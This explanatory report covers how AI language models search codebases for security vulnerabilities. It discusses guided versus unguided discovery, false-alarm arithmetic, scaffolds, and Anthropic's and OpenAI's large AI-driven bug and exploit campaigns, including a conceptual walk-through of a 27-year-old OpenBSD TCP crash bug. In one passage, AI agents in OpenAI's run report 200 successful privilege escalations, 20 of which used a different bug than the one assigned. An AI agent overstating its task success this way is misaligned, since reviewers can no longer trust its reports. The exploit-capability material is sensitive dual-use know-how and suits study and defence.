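# Can AI find software vulnerabilities without being told where they are?

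## What separates finding a bug from confirming one?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can exploit, for instance to read private data or take over the computer running it. AI language models now do some of the work of finding vulnerabilities, but accounts of how well they do it differ widely, partly because people use "finding a vulnerability" to describe two different tasks. In guided analysis, a model judges code that someone or something else has already picked out as suspect, often with a hint about the flaw. In unguided discovery, a model starts with the source code of a whole program and must find a flaw without being pointed to a file, function or mechanism. A model can be good at guided analysis but poor at unguided discovery.

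### The basic terms

Not every bug is a vulnerability. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and gives each one a number, such as CVE-2026-4747 for a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Whoever discovered the bug normally starts the process by asking for a number, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. The body that assigns the numbers, often the software's maker, can refuse the request.

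The CVE programme requires numbered flaws to become public, so an AI system's CVE count lags behind its discoveries. The programme also counts two faults as one vulnerability if one occurs only because of the other.

A CVE number stands for one particular flaw in one particular product. A CWE entry stands for a kind of mistake, such as a missing password check, that programmers make again and again in different products. CWE is short for Common Weakness Enumeration, and MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* puts the size of the list at over 900 weaknesses. (MITRE is the American non-profit that maintains it.)

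"Zero-day" has two meanings. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses it for any vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, as this report does. Google's threat analysts use it only for vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a public patch existed (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*). Using that narrower definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and 78 in 2024. Anthropic reports that a single model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, but attackers have never exploited most of them, so the two counts are not comparable.

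An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or fixed but still present on machines whose owners have not installed the update. Xiao and colleagues write that n-days cause a large share of real-world harm, and that the fix shows an attacker where to look.

A proof of concept is an input or script that triggers a suspected flaw, often crashing the program. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, 18 recent security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. It produced a proof of concept for 14 of the bugs but a working exploit for only 8. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also distinguishes "exploitable", which describes how easily an attacker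 could use a flaw, from "exploited", which means that somebody has used it.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To search a program, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the output. Inside a scaffold, the model can act as an agent, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command, perhaps hundreds of times. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple scaffold, in which the program and its source code are in a container, an isolated environment without internet access. The model first ranks the files by how likely they are to hold an interesting bug, from 1 for a file that only defines some constants to 5 for a file that takes in raw data from the internet.

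Separate copies of the model then search the files, starting with the highest-ranked. Each copy gets a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." It reads the code, identifies a possible bug, and runs the program to test whether the bug is real. It then either submits a bug report with a proof of concept or concludes that there is no bug. A final copy reviews the reports and drops those that are technically correct but trivial.

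### The stages of the work

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort objects to treating all of this as one ability. He works at AISLE, which sells a competing system, but his objection is sound regardless. He separates scanning a large codebase, detecting the flaw in the right piece of code, triage and verification, writing the patch and, sometimes, building an exploit. Triage and verification are different enough to split, since one judges how serious a flaw is and the other checks that it is real. That makes six stages: choosing where to look, spotting the flaw, confirming it, rating it, fixing it and exploiting it.

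Choosing where to look is also called localization, the task of identifying which files or functions contain a vulnerability. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from spotting, or detection, which means judging whether code that somebody has already selected is vulnerable.

Spotting a flaw in code only gives a reason to suspect a bug. A person or machine may notice that nothing seems to check a certain number and conclude that an attacker could supply a bad one, but the check may be in another file. Confirming the bug requires evidence, usually from building a proof of concept and running it. This works extremely well for memory errors, because a tool called a sanitizer stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all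 112 were real.

Other flaws don't cause a crash. If a login page lets a stranger in through a forgotten side route, the program runs exactly as written but does something its owners didn't intend. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a near-perfect check for these logic bugs. A person has to judge what the program was meant to do, so a count of "found" logic bugs deserves more suspicion than a count of crashes.

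A confirmed bug may still be a minor one. Rating its severity usually means scoring it under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Carlini and colleagues had professional reviewers look at 198 of the model's reports, and the reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The rating can depend on an attempt at exploitation, so the stages do not always happen in the same order. The source code suggested that a standard protection would make the FreeBSD flaw useless to an attacker, but the protection did not apply there, which the researchers learned only when the model tried to exploit the flaw.

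Fixing is often the slowest stage because it depends on people. By April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's team had found. Exploitation can fail even when every earlier stage has succeeded. The same team found memory flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans the model had not managed to exploit any of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates discovery from exploit development for a similar reason. It concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development, but that the size of the advance in discovery is uncertain.

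Guided analysis always skips the choice of where to look. Its most common form, a single question to a model without tools, also skips confirmation because the model cannot run anything. Fort acknowledges this about AISLE's own tests of small models, which he calls narrower probes rather than tests of discovery across a whole codebase.

Writers use "triage" in two senses. In security practice it means sorting incoming reports by urgency, and Carlini and colleagues use it for the sorting they do before they notify maintainers. Some writers use it for judging whether code at a given location is vulnerable, but "guided analysis" is a less ambiguous name for that.

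### Six amounts of help

Finding a bug in a program takes several steps, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a photo library consists of 3,000 source files. A photo in its format can carry a caption, stored as a number giving the caption's length, followed by the text. A function named `read_caption` copies as many bytes as that number specifies and passes them on for display, without checking how much data is actually there. If the caption is 10 bytes long but the number is 5,000, the function copies the caption and the next 4,990 bytes in memory, which may contain someone else's data.

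Most of the library calls `read_caption` only after a general check that would reject such a photo, but the code for an old version of the format skips that check. This mistake is an example of MITRE's *CWE-130*, improper handling of a length field that does not match its data. Heartbleed, a real bug of this class, could leak memory that held private cryptographic keys.

When the model is given the whole program, it must work out for itself that photos come from strangers, that captions are one of many things the library reads, and that the code for an obsolete format is worth examining. It does not know what kind of mistake to look for, or whether there is one.

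A model given the program and a weakness class, such as the description of CWE-130, can ignore every kind of mistake except mishandled lengths. It can search for places where a number from a file controls how much data is copied. There may be two hundred of these in the library, nearly all of them safe. Priyanshu and colleagues test models at this level. The model receives a project's code, a general description of a weakness and a set of read-only commands, and has to name the files at fault. It cannot run the program, so the test covers choosing where to look and spotting the bug, but not confirming it with a proof of concept.

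When the model is given only one file, perhaps thirty functions remain, and it has to decide which of them handle data from outside. The comparison is missing from this file, but the careless old-format code is in another, so the model can suspect `read_caption` but cannot confirm that a bad number ever reaches it.

When the model sees only one function of a dozen lines, the unchecked copy is what stands out most. The model only has to notice the copy and say what would happen if the number were too large. Whether the number can be too large depends on code the model has not seen.

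Suppose the person asking supplies the function with a hint about the mechanism, saying that the length comes straight from the photo file and that old-format photos skip the general check. The hint answers the question that the function alone left open, leaving little more than arithmetic. Fort's test on the FreeBSD flaw was close to this. He isolated the faulty function and told the models that its length value came from a network packet.

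A fix for the photo library might add one line that rejects a caption longer than the remaining data. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the bug is, infer how it works, and tell that the maintainers consider it real. An advisory without the fix reveals less, perhaps only that a malformed photo can expose memory. The model still has to work out which photos reach the function by the old route and build a proof of concept. An attacker would also have to turn the leak into something useful.

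Discovery is strictly unguided only when the model gets the whole program and no other help. Naming a weakness class is partial guidance, because it narrows the mechanism but leaves the location open. Once the model is given a single file or something narrower, the work is guided analysis, though it matters who chose the file. In Anthropic's scaffold, each copy of the model concentrates on one file, but the model itself ranked the files without knowing where any bug was, so the system as a whole did the searching. If a tester who knows the answer supplies the same file, the tester has done the searching, even if the model receives identical text.

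### Any bug, or one particular bug

Tests also differ in what counts as success. An open-ended search counts any real vulnerability, while a test of recovering a known bug counts only one particular documented vulnerability. A model that misses the known bug in `read_caption` but reports a real flaw in the code that handles colour profiles would succeed in the open-ended search and fail the recovery test.

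Carlini and colleagues ran open-ended searches for zero-days. Priyanshu and colleagues test whether a model can find a known bug, and score its answer against the files that the real fix changed. Xiao and colleagues also test models on known bugs, but they give the model the fix. They accept a proof of concept only if it crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one, which shows that the model triggered the intended bug rather than a different one.

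A model's score can depend heavily on whether the crash it causes must come from the bug described. CyberGym tests whether a model can produce a crash from a description of each of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. Epoch AI notes that, according to Anthropic, leading models cause a crash in at least 95% of the tasks if crashes from any bug count. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions don't make it clear enough that only the described bug counts. If so, some of the recorded failures are real bugs that are missing from the answer key.

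Recovery tests use documented bugs, so they have an answer key that lets researchers measure what share of the bugs a model missed and compare models on equal terms. But a documented bug may have been in the model's training data, and Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days largely because they could not always tell whether a model had discovered a bug or remembered it. Zero-days remove that doubt but have no answer key, so when a model reports forty real flaws in a program, researchers can't tell whether it missed four others or four hundred.

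## Why is searching a whole codebase harder than judging one function?

Almost all the code in a mature program is safe, so a search has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to find a bug. The model also has to pick out a few important lines from a large amount of other code. It often misses them, so a search usually takes many attempts. A test on a single function doesn't measure these difficulties.

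### Most functions are safe

A model's sensitivity is the share of vulnerable code it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe code it doesn't flag. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a model judges each one separately with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag 9 of the vulnerable functions, but also 10% of the 9,990 safe ones, which is 999. Fewer than 1% of its 1,008 reports would be correct.

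The same model would look excellent on a test set of 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions. It would flag 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, so 90% of its reports would be right. Better sensitivity would barely help with the whole program, because a model that caught all 10 bugs would still bury them under 999 false alarms. Better specificity helps a great deal:

| Specificity | Real bugs flagged | Safe functions flagged | Share of reports that are right |
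|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

If the model is right about 99.9% of safe functions, a reviewer has 19 reports to read, and about half of them are real. To match its result on the balanced test set, the model can be wrong about only one safe function in 10,000.

A specificity of 90% would be too generous an estimate for older models. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested models on files with a known bug and on the same files after the fix. The reported scores imply that GPT-4 Turbo flagged about 100 of the 105 fixed files in one bug category.

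False alarms cost money because somebody has to check them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) assumes that an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, so each report costs $50 to $500 to check. At those rates, checking the 1,008 reports in the example would cost roughly $50,000 to $500,000, or $5,600 to $56,000 per real bug. With 99.9% specificity, the cost would fall to about $100 to $1,050 per real bug.

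Requiring every report to include a working proof of concept removes the false alarms if the test is sound, because no input can trigger a bug that isn't there. If the model can build a test for 8 of the 9 real bugs it flagged, a reviewer gets 8 reports, all correct. But the model still has to attempt 1,008 tests to produce those 8, so much of the work moves from the reviewer to the computer. The requirement also discards the real bug for which the model couldn't build a test, and it doesn't help find the vulnerable function that the model never flagged. It also depends on a reliable way to recognise success, which sanitizers provide for memory errors but not for most logic bugs.

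### More code to read

A model's accuracy can fall as it is given more code, whereas the invented example assumed that it judged every function equally well. An early measurement comes from the security researcher Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025). Heelan had found a bug by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol, and wanted to see whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too. The bug was a use-after-free in the code that handles logins through the Kerberos authentication system. In a use-after-free, the program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it.

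Heelan gave o3 only part of ksmbd. He chose the code for one command, "session setup", and the functions it calls, up to three calls deep, because that depth took in everything needed to understand the bug. He also included the code that receives requests and passes them on. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). He told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs and to prefer reporting nothing over raising a false alarm.

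o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan also counted 66 runs in which it reported no bug, and 28 false reports. (The counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) Of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

He then gave o3 the code for all the commands at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and it found the Kerberos bug in only 1 of 100 runs. With a single success, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.03% and 5%, but the drop from 8 to 1 is probably more than chance.

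While reading the other reports from this larger test, Heelan found a bug he hadn't known about, now numbered CVE-2025-37899. Two connections can share one SMB session, and if one logs off, ksmbd releases the user's record while the other may still be using it. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio in this case at about 1 to 50, compared with 8 correct reports to 28 false ones in the smaller test.

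The new bug was a zero-day, but Heelan had given o3 a good deal of guidance by choosing the part of the kernel and the commands to examine and naming the type of bug. The new bug also closely resembled the old one. It was a use-after-free in the same file and affected the same user record.

Later in 2025, the security researcher Caleb Gross (noperator) reproduced the Kerberos find much more reliably, as described in *slice*. His tool, Slice, starts with the whole ksmbd folder of 58 files and 26,400 lines. It first uses CodeQL, a program that searches source code for patterns, to list every place where the code might release some memory and use it later, which gave 1,722 candidates. Limiting the number of function calls between the release and the use cut the list to 217. GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, then rejected all but 9, and the larger GPT-5 reduced those to 1, which was the Kerberos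 bug. Slice found the bug in each of ten consecutive runs, at an average cost of $3.35.

Slice addresses both of these problems. GPT-5 sees only the code around one candidate, so there is little to distract it, and filtering has already improved the odds from 1 real bug in 1,722 candidates to 1 in 9. But GPT-5 is also a newer model than o3, so the filtering may not fully explain the result. Gross also knew which bug he was looking for. He specified the folder and the type of bug, and when CodeQL's standard searches missed it, he wrote a broader one and checked that its results included the bug. Both experiments started in the right subsystem, but in a talk that October, Gross counted roughly 3,000 subsystems in the Linux kernel and argued that the bottleneck is often deciding which of them to examine.

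Sovrano and colleagues varied the amount of code more systematically, moving the vulnerable lines from 15 real bugs to different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. The models, from 2023 and 2024, missed more bugs in longer files, but position mattered even more than length. They tended to overlook bugs near the end and wrongly flag something near the beginning. Cutting real files into smaller pieces raised the share of bugs found by an average of over 37% in relative terms. GPT-4o, for example, went from finding 31% of cross-site scripting bugs to 41%. False alarms also rose, mostly because the code that made a suspicious line safe had ended up in another piece.

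Newer models differ in how extra code affects them. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on single C functions fell from 75.6% to 51.0% when the input also included the functions they call. Including those functions made no significant difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. *RepoReasoner* (2026), which tests general reasoning about code rather than security, found a similar difference between two closely related models. When the context grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, Qwen-2.5-14B's score rose from 36.0% to 40.3%, while the score of a version specialised for code fell from 40.4% to 37.8%.

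The most likely explanation for these results is that irrelevant code makes bugs harder to detect, and a whole program consists mostly of irrelevant code. Length alone doesn't explain them. Within single functions, *SoK* (2025) found that longer code was if anything easier to judge, and that the position of the bug made no difference. *LLMxCPG* describes a system that got better at detection when it removed 68% to 91% of the code but kept the parts that bear on a possible bug. Too little code can also mislead a model. According to *Chasing Shadows* (2025), 8 of 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens, which is too short for many vulnerable functions.

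Two tests from 2026 suggest that codebase size matters much less when the model is told which flaw to look for. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), an agent is given a known flaw in a software library and has to decide whether it affects a program that uses the library. GPT-5.5 still scored 85.0% on the largest programs, which had up to 1.9 million lines, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.2% on the smallest programs to 71.0% on the largest. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) used the Vulnerability Localization Benchmark, where the model has to find the faulty files and is given only the weakness class. Every model's score, including GPT-5.5's, fell sharply as the codebase grew. The two tests require different kinds of answer, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but VEX-Bench shows that GPT-5.5 can work in a large codebase when told which flaw to consider.

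In a whole codebase, code that looks unsafe appears in many harmless places as well as in the vulnerable one, a problem Vijay and colleagues call signal dilution. Their small model, Antares-3B, scored 0.55 out of 1 on the easiest quarter of the tasks and under 0.04 on the most complex quarter.

Longer searches didn't solve this. GPT-5.5 improved slightly when it could issue 30 commands per task instead of 15, but it did much worse with 100 because it collected suspicious files faster than it could rule them out. Agents can also stop too early. In *Antaeus* (2026), a paper on logic bugs, agents given a ranked list of functions examined more candidates but still gave up before reaching the vulnerable ones.

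### Many attempts

Language models give different answers on different runs, so the obvious remedy for a low success rate is to try again. If a single run finds a bug with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At Heelan's 8% success rate per run, 28 runs give a 90% chance of finding the bug. At 1%, it takes 230 runs. That 1% is uncertain, and a true rate of 5% would mean about 45 runs, while 0.03% would mean more than 7,000.

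The cost of the successful run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the search. If each run costs $5 and has a 1% chance of finding the bug, finding it takes 100 runs on average, or $500. A 90% chance of finding it costs $1,150. Nobody knows in advance which run will succeed, so whoever is searching has to pay for the failed runs too. Failed runs also produce false reports that somebody has to check. At the rate in Heelan's smaller test, 28 runs would yield about 8 false reports and 2 correct ones. For this reason, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* counts the cost of Anthropic's whole campaign on the operating system OpenBSD, which was just under $20,000.

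The formula also assumes that p is the same for every run and that the runs are independent. But repeated runs of one model with one prompt share the same weaknesses. If the model gets wrong how two parts of a program interact, it may make the same mistake every time. If the scaffold never selects the right file, every run fails.

An average success rate can hide bugs that a model never finds. Suppose a program has ten bugs, and a model finds five of them in 16% of runs and the other five never. Its average is 8%, so the formula predicts that 28 runs will find about nine of the ten. They will actually find about five, and more runs won't find a sixth. The results in *Antaeus* fit this pattern. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the system found 20 of 35 known vulnerabilities, and on average it found a confirmed vulnerability in more than 85% of its runs. Bad luck can't explain most of the 15 misses if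 the system finds other bugs that consistently. A different model or a different way of dividing the code would probably help more than further runs.

The same problem makes it hard to estimate how many bugs remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains why this method fails for fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. The method requires two independent samples, which fuzzing doesn't provide, and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same bug. Two runs of a language model aren't independent either, so if both report the same five bugs, those may be all the bugs there are or only the ones this model finds easily.

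Fuzzing also provides the best evidence on how the computing power needed for a search grows. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 programs and calculated what would happen with more machines. Twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time, but the number of machines needed to find additional bugs in the same time would grow exponentially, so each new bug might require twice as many machines as the last. They assumed that the machines coordinate without overhead, so real searches would need even more.

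Böhme and Falk explain this by extending the formula above so that each bug i has its own probability p_i of being triggered by a random input. The expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all bugs. The bugs that are easiest to trigger turn up early. If the remaining bugs have probabilities of one in a million, one in ten million and one in a hundred million, each takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. Once the company has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month.

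This is one reason to be careful with reproductions such as Slice. When a bug is already known, the designer can adjust the tool until it finds the bug, and the search can stop there. The $3.35 it cost to find that bug again is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of finding an unknown one.

The exponential law may not hold in the same form for language models, because a model uses the code to direct its search, whereas a fuzzer searches mostly at random. A better model can also raise the probability of finding a particular bug in each run, which extra machines can't do. In Heelan's smaller test, which gave each model the same 3,300 lines, the success rate rose from 0% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3% with Sonnet 3.7 and 8% with o3.

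## How do AI systems search code when nobody tells them where to look?

When nobody tells an AI system where a bug is, it has to start by guessing. The pipelines that Anthropic and OpenAI have described both begin with a model choosing which parts of the code to examine. Other copies of the model then examine those parts one at a time. Each copy is doing something close to guided analysis, except that another copy of the model, not a person, chose where it should look. If the first step leaves out the right file, the later steps will probably never find the bug.

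People used to supply much more of this structure. Alden (2026) recounts in *A flood of useful security reports* that Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, tried language models on the task in 2024. The models could identify real problems in small benchmark programs, but only with a lot of structure and guidance. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in important open-source software, including the Linux kernel, with far less structure.

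### Anthropic's scaffold

In the scaffold that Carlini and colleagues used for Claude Mythos Preview, the model rates each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold a bug, and separate agents search one file each, starting with the highest rated. Giving each agent a different file lets many work at once and stops them from all finding the same bug, which could otherwise happen hundreds of times. The ratings save the team from paying for agents to study files that are unlikely to hold a bug. The rating criteria, such as whether a file handles logins or data from the internet, apply to any program, so the model can rate a file highly without having noticed anything wrong in it.

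An agent focuses on its own file but can read the whole project, and it can add logging or use a debugger when it runs the program. In the invented photo library, an agent assigned to the file containing `read_caption` could notice the unchecked copy and then search other files for a caller that skips the general check. An agent assigned to the old-format code could notice the skipped check and follow the calls to `read_caption`. The search could therefore find this bug from either file, if the model ranks at least one of them highly enough for an agent to reach it.

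The model judges what matters before the search and again afterwards, when a final agent drops trivial bugs. People still choose which program to search, and Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. After the initial request, though, the model found almost all of the vulnerabilities without human help. The search that found the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw took several hours and covered hundreds of files. The team concludes from it that an expert with limited time skips a file by assuming somebody checked it long ago, whereas a model can examine essentially every important file. Deciding which files are important still takes judgement, but it no longer has to depend on which ones an expert thinks are worth the time.

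With one extra step, the same routine works on software whose source code isn't public. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from the compiled program. The agents then search that code and check any suspected flaws against the compiled program. Anthropic says it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. The vendors had not patched any of them when Anthropic wrote about them, so outsiders could not check the claim.

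### The OpenBSD bug

The best-known bug found with the scaffold is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The bug let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. Other researchers have since tried to find the same bug with other models.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. In the original design, the receiver could only acknowledge everything up to a certain byte. If it had bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 but was missing 11 to 14, it could acknowledge only the first ten, and the sender would resend bytes 15 to 20 even though they had already arrived. Selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver report separate ranges. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

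An OpenBSD machine sending data keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of bytes it has sent but the other side hasn't acknowledged. In this example the list has one hole, bytes 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the kernel goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any hole the acknowledged range covers. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap further on, the kernel adds a hole to the end of the list.

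The code checked that the end of the acknowledged range fell within the data currently being sent, but it didn't check the start. That omission is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. The code also didn't check that the list still had a hole before attaching a new one. If a single acknowledgement deleted the only hole and then added another, the kernel would try to attach the new hole to nothing, and the machine would crash.

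The second mistake also looks harmless, because deleting the hole and adding a new one seem unable to happen together. The acknowledged range has to start at or before byte 11 to delete the hole, but after byte 20, the highest byte acknowledged so far, to add a new one, and no ordinary number meets both conditions.

TCP's byte numbers are 32 bits long, so after about 4.3 billion they wrap around to zero, like the hours on a clock. Whether one number comes before another depends on which way round the circle is shorter. OpenBSD determined the order by subtracting one number from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works when the numbers are less than half the circle apart, as they always are in genuine traffic.

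Suppose the circle had only 100 numbers and the acknowledged range started at 65. Counting forward from 11 to 65 takes 54 steps, more than half the circle, so the comparison puts 65 before 11. Counting forward from 20 to 65 takes 45 steps, less than half the circle, so the comparison also puts 65 after 20. Both conditions now hold, so the kernel deletes the only hole and then tries to attach another to it. An attacker can send such a distant number only because the code never checks where the range starts.

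Each mistake is easy to excuse on its own. To see the bug, a model has to connect the two and question a comparison that is correct for all real traffic. Choosing the right file was probably easier than understanding the bug in this case, because code that processes TCP packets takes in raw data from the internet and so fits the description of a file ranked 5.

The OpenBSD campaign took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, an average of less than $20 per run. The run that found the SACK bug cost under $50, about a four-hundredth of the total, but spending only that much would have required knowing in advance which run would succeed. The other runs produced several dozen more findings. If that means between 36 and 60, the average finding cost roughly $330 to $560.

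The agents had different files to concentrate on, so most of them probably never studied the SACK code closely. One success in a thousand runs therefore doesn't mean that each run had a 0.1% chance of finding the bug. The campaign's cost came largely from covering the whole system, whereas the repeated runs in Heelan's experiments with o3 all read the same code.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

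OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a much larger search. In mid-October, the company ran an unreleased model on the latest Linux kernel to look for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* reports that a first group of agents, the scouts, picked out the parts that matter for security and that a user with few privileges can reach, about 7% of the code. Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a news article in Spanish, reports 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million lines. The average target was therefore around 560 lines, about a sixth of what Heelan gave o3 in his smaller test.

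A second group, the analysts, went through the targets and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Triage agents then tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash without doing harm. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, or 74.7%. Other agents tested which of the most promising bugs would give an ordinary user full control. After merging results that came from the same flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct privilege-escalation vulnerabilities. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per vulnerability.

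A reproduction rate of 74.7% is remarkably high for a search this large. In the invented program with 10,000 functions, less than 1% of the reports from a model with 90% specificity were right. OpenAI's analysts may have been much more accurate than that model, but the scouts had also improved the odds by first removing code where this kind of flaw was unlikely. Some of the 584 candidates that the triage agents couldn't reproduce may also be real, since a virtual machine doesn't imitate every device the kernel supports.

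OpenAI wrote that the main operational challenge, more than discovery, was working out which findings could be reproduced, which security boundary they crossed and which should go to the kernel's maintainers first. That is a fair description of the workload, because 2,308 reports are too many for a research team to check by hand, but it doesn't show that the agents found most of the bugs.

The agents' reports of success also needed checking. In an early run, they reported 200 successful privilege escalations, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. Those 20 could count as evidence of real bugs in an open-ended search, but they didn't show that the assigned bugs were serious. OpenAI tightened the rules of the task and added an independent check that each success used the intended bug. Its security researchers also review every report before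 it goes to the maintainers.

According to Enter.co, a July run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 privilege-escalation flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws. The newer model may have chosen better targets, noticed more possible flaws in them, or been better at proving the ones it noticed, but these totals don't show how much each contributed.

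One of Anthropic's regular tests gives every model the same starting points. The company runs each model once from each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades of severity, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275. Better ranking of locations can't explain that gain, so at least part of the recent progress has come from what a model does after it knows where to begin.

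OpenAI also tried its pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for attacks on a hardened kernel with less code exposed to attackers. Help Net Security reports that the pipeline found 21 privilege escalations in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. Reducing the exposed code made the search far cheaper overall than the main run, but it left much less to find, and each escalation cost somewhat more.

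### Narrowing the search by rule

A system can also choose its targets without a language model. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a pipeline that first narrows down the code with static analysis, which examines source code without running it. A reachability filter of this kind maps which functions call which others. It starts from the functions that receive input from outside, follows the calls and discards every function it can't reach. In the photo library, the filter would keep `read_caption`, because a chain of calls leads to it from the function that opens a photo, and would discard a test that only the developers run.

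In OpenAnt's evaluation, the filter reduced 64,132 functions to 2,281 (a 96.4% cut) before a model read any of them. Without the filter, the same analysis would have cost about $23,700. A later step, which tests each suspected flaw by reasoning about whether an attacker could exploit it, left 190 candidates. These covered more than 30 types of flaw, including ways around permission checks, which a sanitizer would not detect.

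A cut of that size would leave about 356 of the 10,000 functions in the invented program. If all 10 vulnerable functions were among them, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise about 35 false alarms instead of 999. About a fifth of its reports would be right, compared with fewer than one in a hundred before, even though the model would be no better.

The weak point is the assumption that all 10 survive. Programs often choose which function to call only while they are running, and a map made from the source code can miss those connections. CodeQL's standard searches also missed the Kerberos bug, and nobody would have noticed the miss in a search for unknown bugs. A scouting model can pick up clues that a map of calls lacks, such as a comment explaining when a function runs, but its answers may vary from one run to the next.

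Sometimes the programming language helps narrow the search. Carlini and colleagues describe a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates cloud customers who share a computer. The developers had written the monitor in a memory-safe language, which prevents most errors of this kind but allows exceptions. In Rust, for example, a programmer has to mark code that manipulates memory directly with the word `unsafe`. Mythos Preview found the error in one such operation. A search for memory errors can start at these marks, but they don't help find logic bugs, which can be anywhere.

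### Narrowing the search by method

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* that many searches fail because of poor method. The agent may examine the wrong part of the program, settle for a nearby bug that nobody could exploit, stop before building a test or lose track of the underlying cause. Their system, EvoHunt, gives the agent a playbook of written instructions on which parts of a program to inspect first, when to move from searching to testing and what evidence a report needs.

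The playbook starts empty. One agent searches projects with known vulnerabilities, a second compares its findings with the right answers, and a third revises the playbook to address the failures. The model and its tools stay the same throughout. The researchers built playbooks with two models, using 813 vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025. The finished playbooks were 1,616 and 2,177 lines long.

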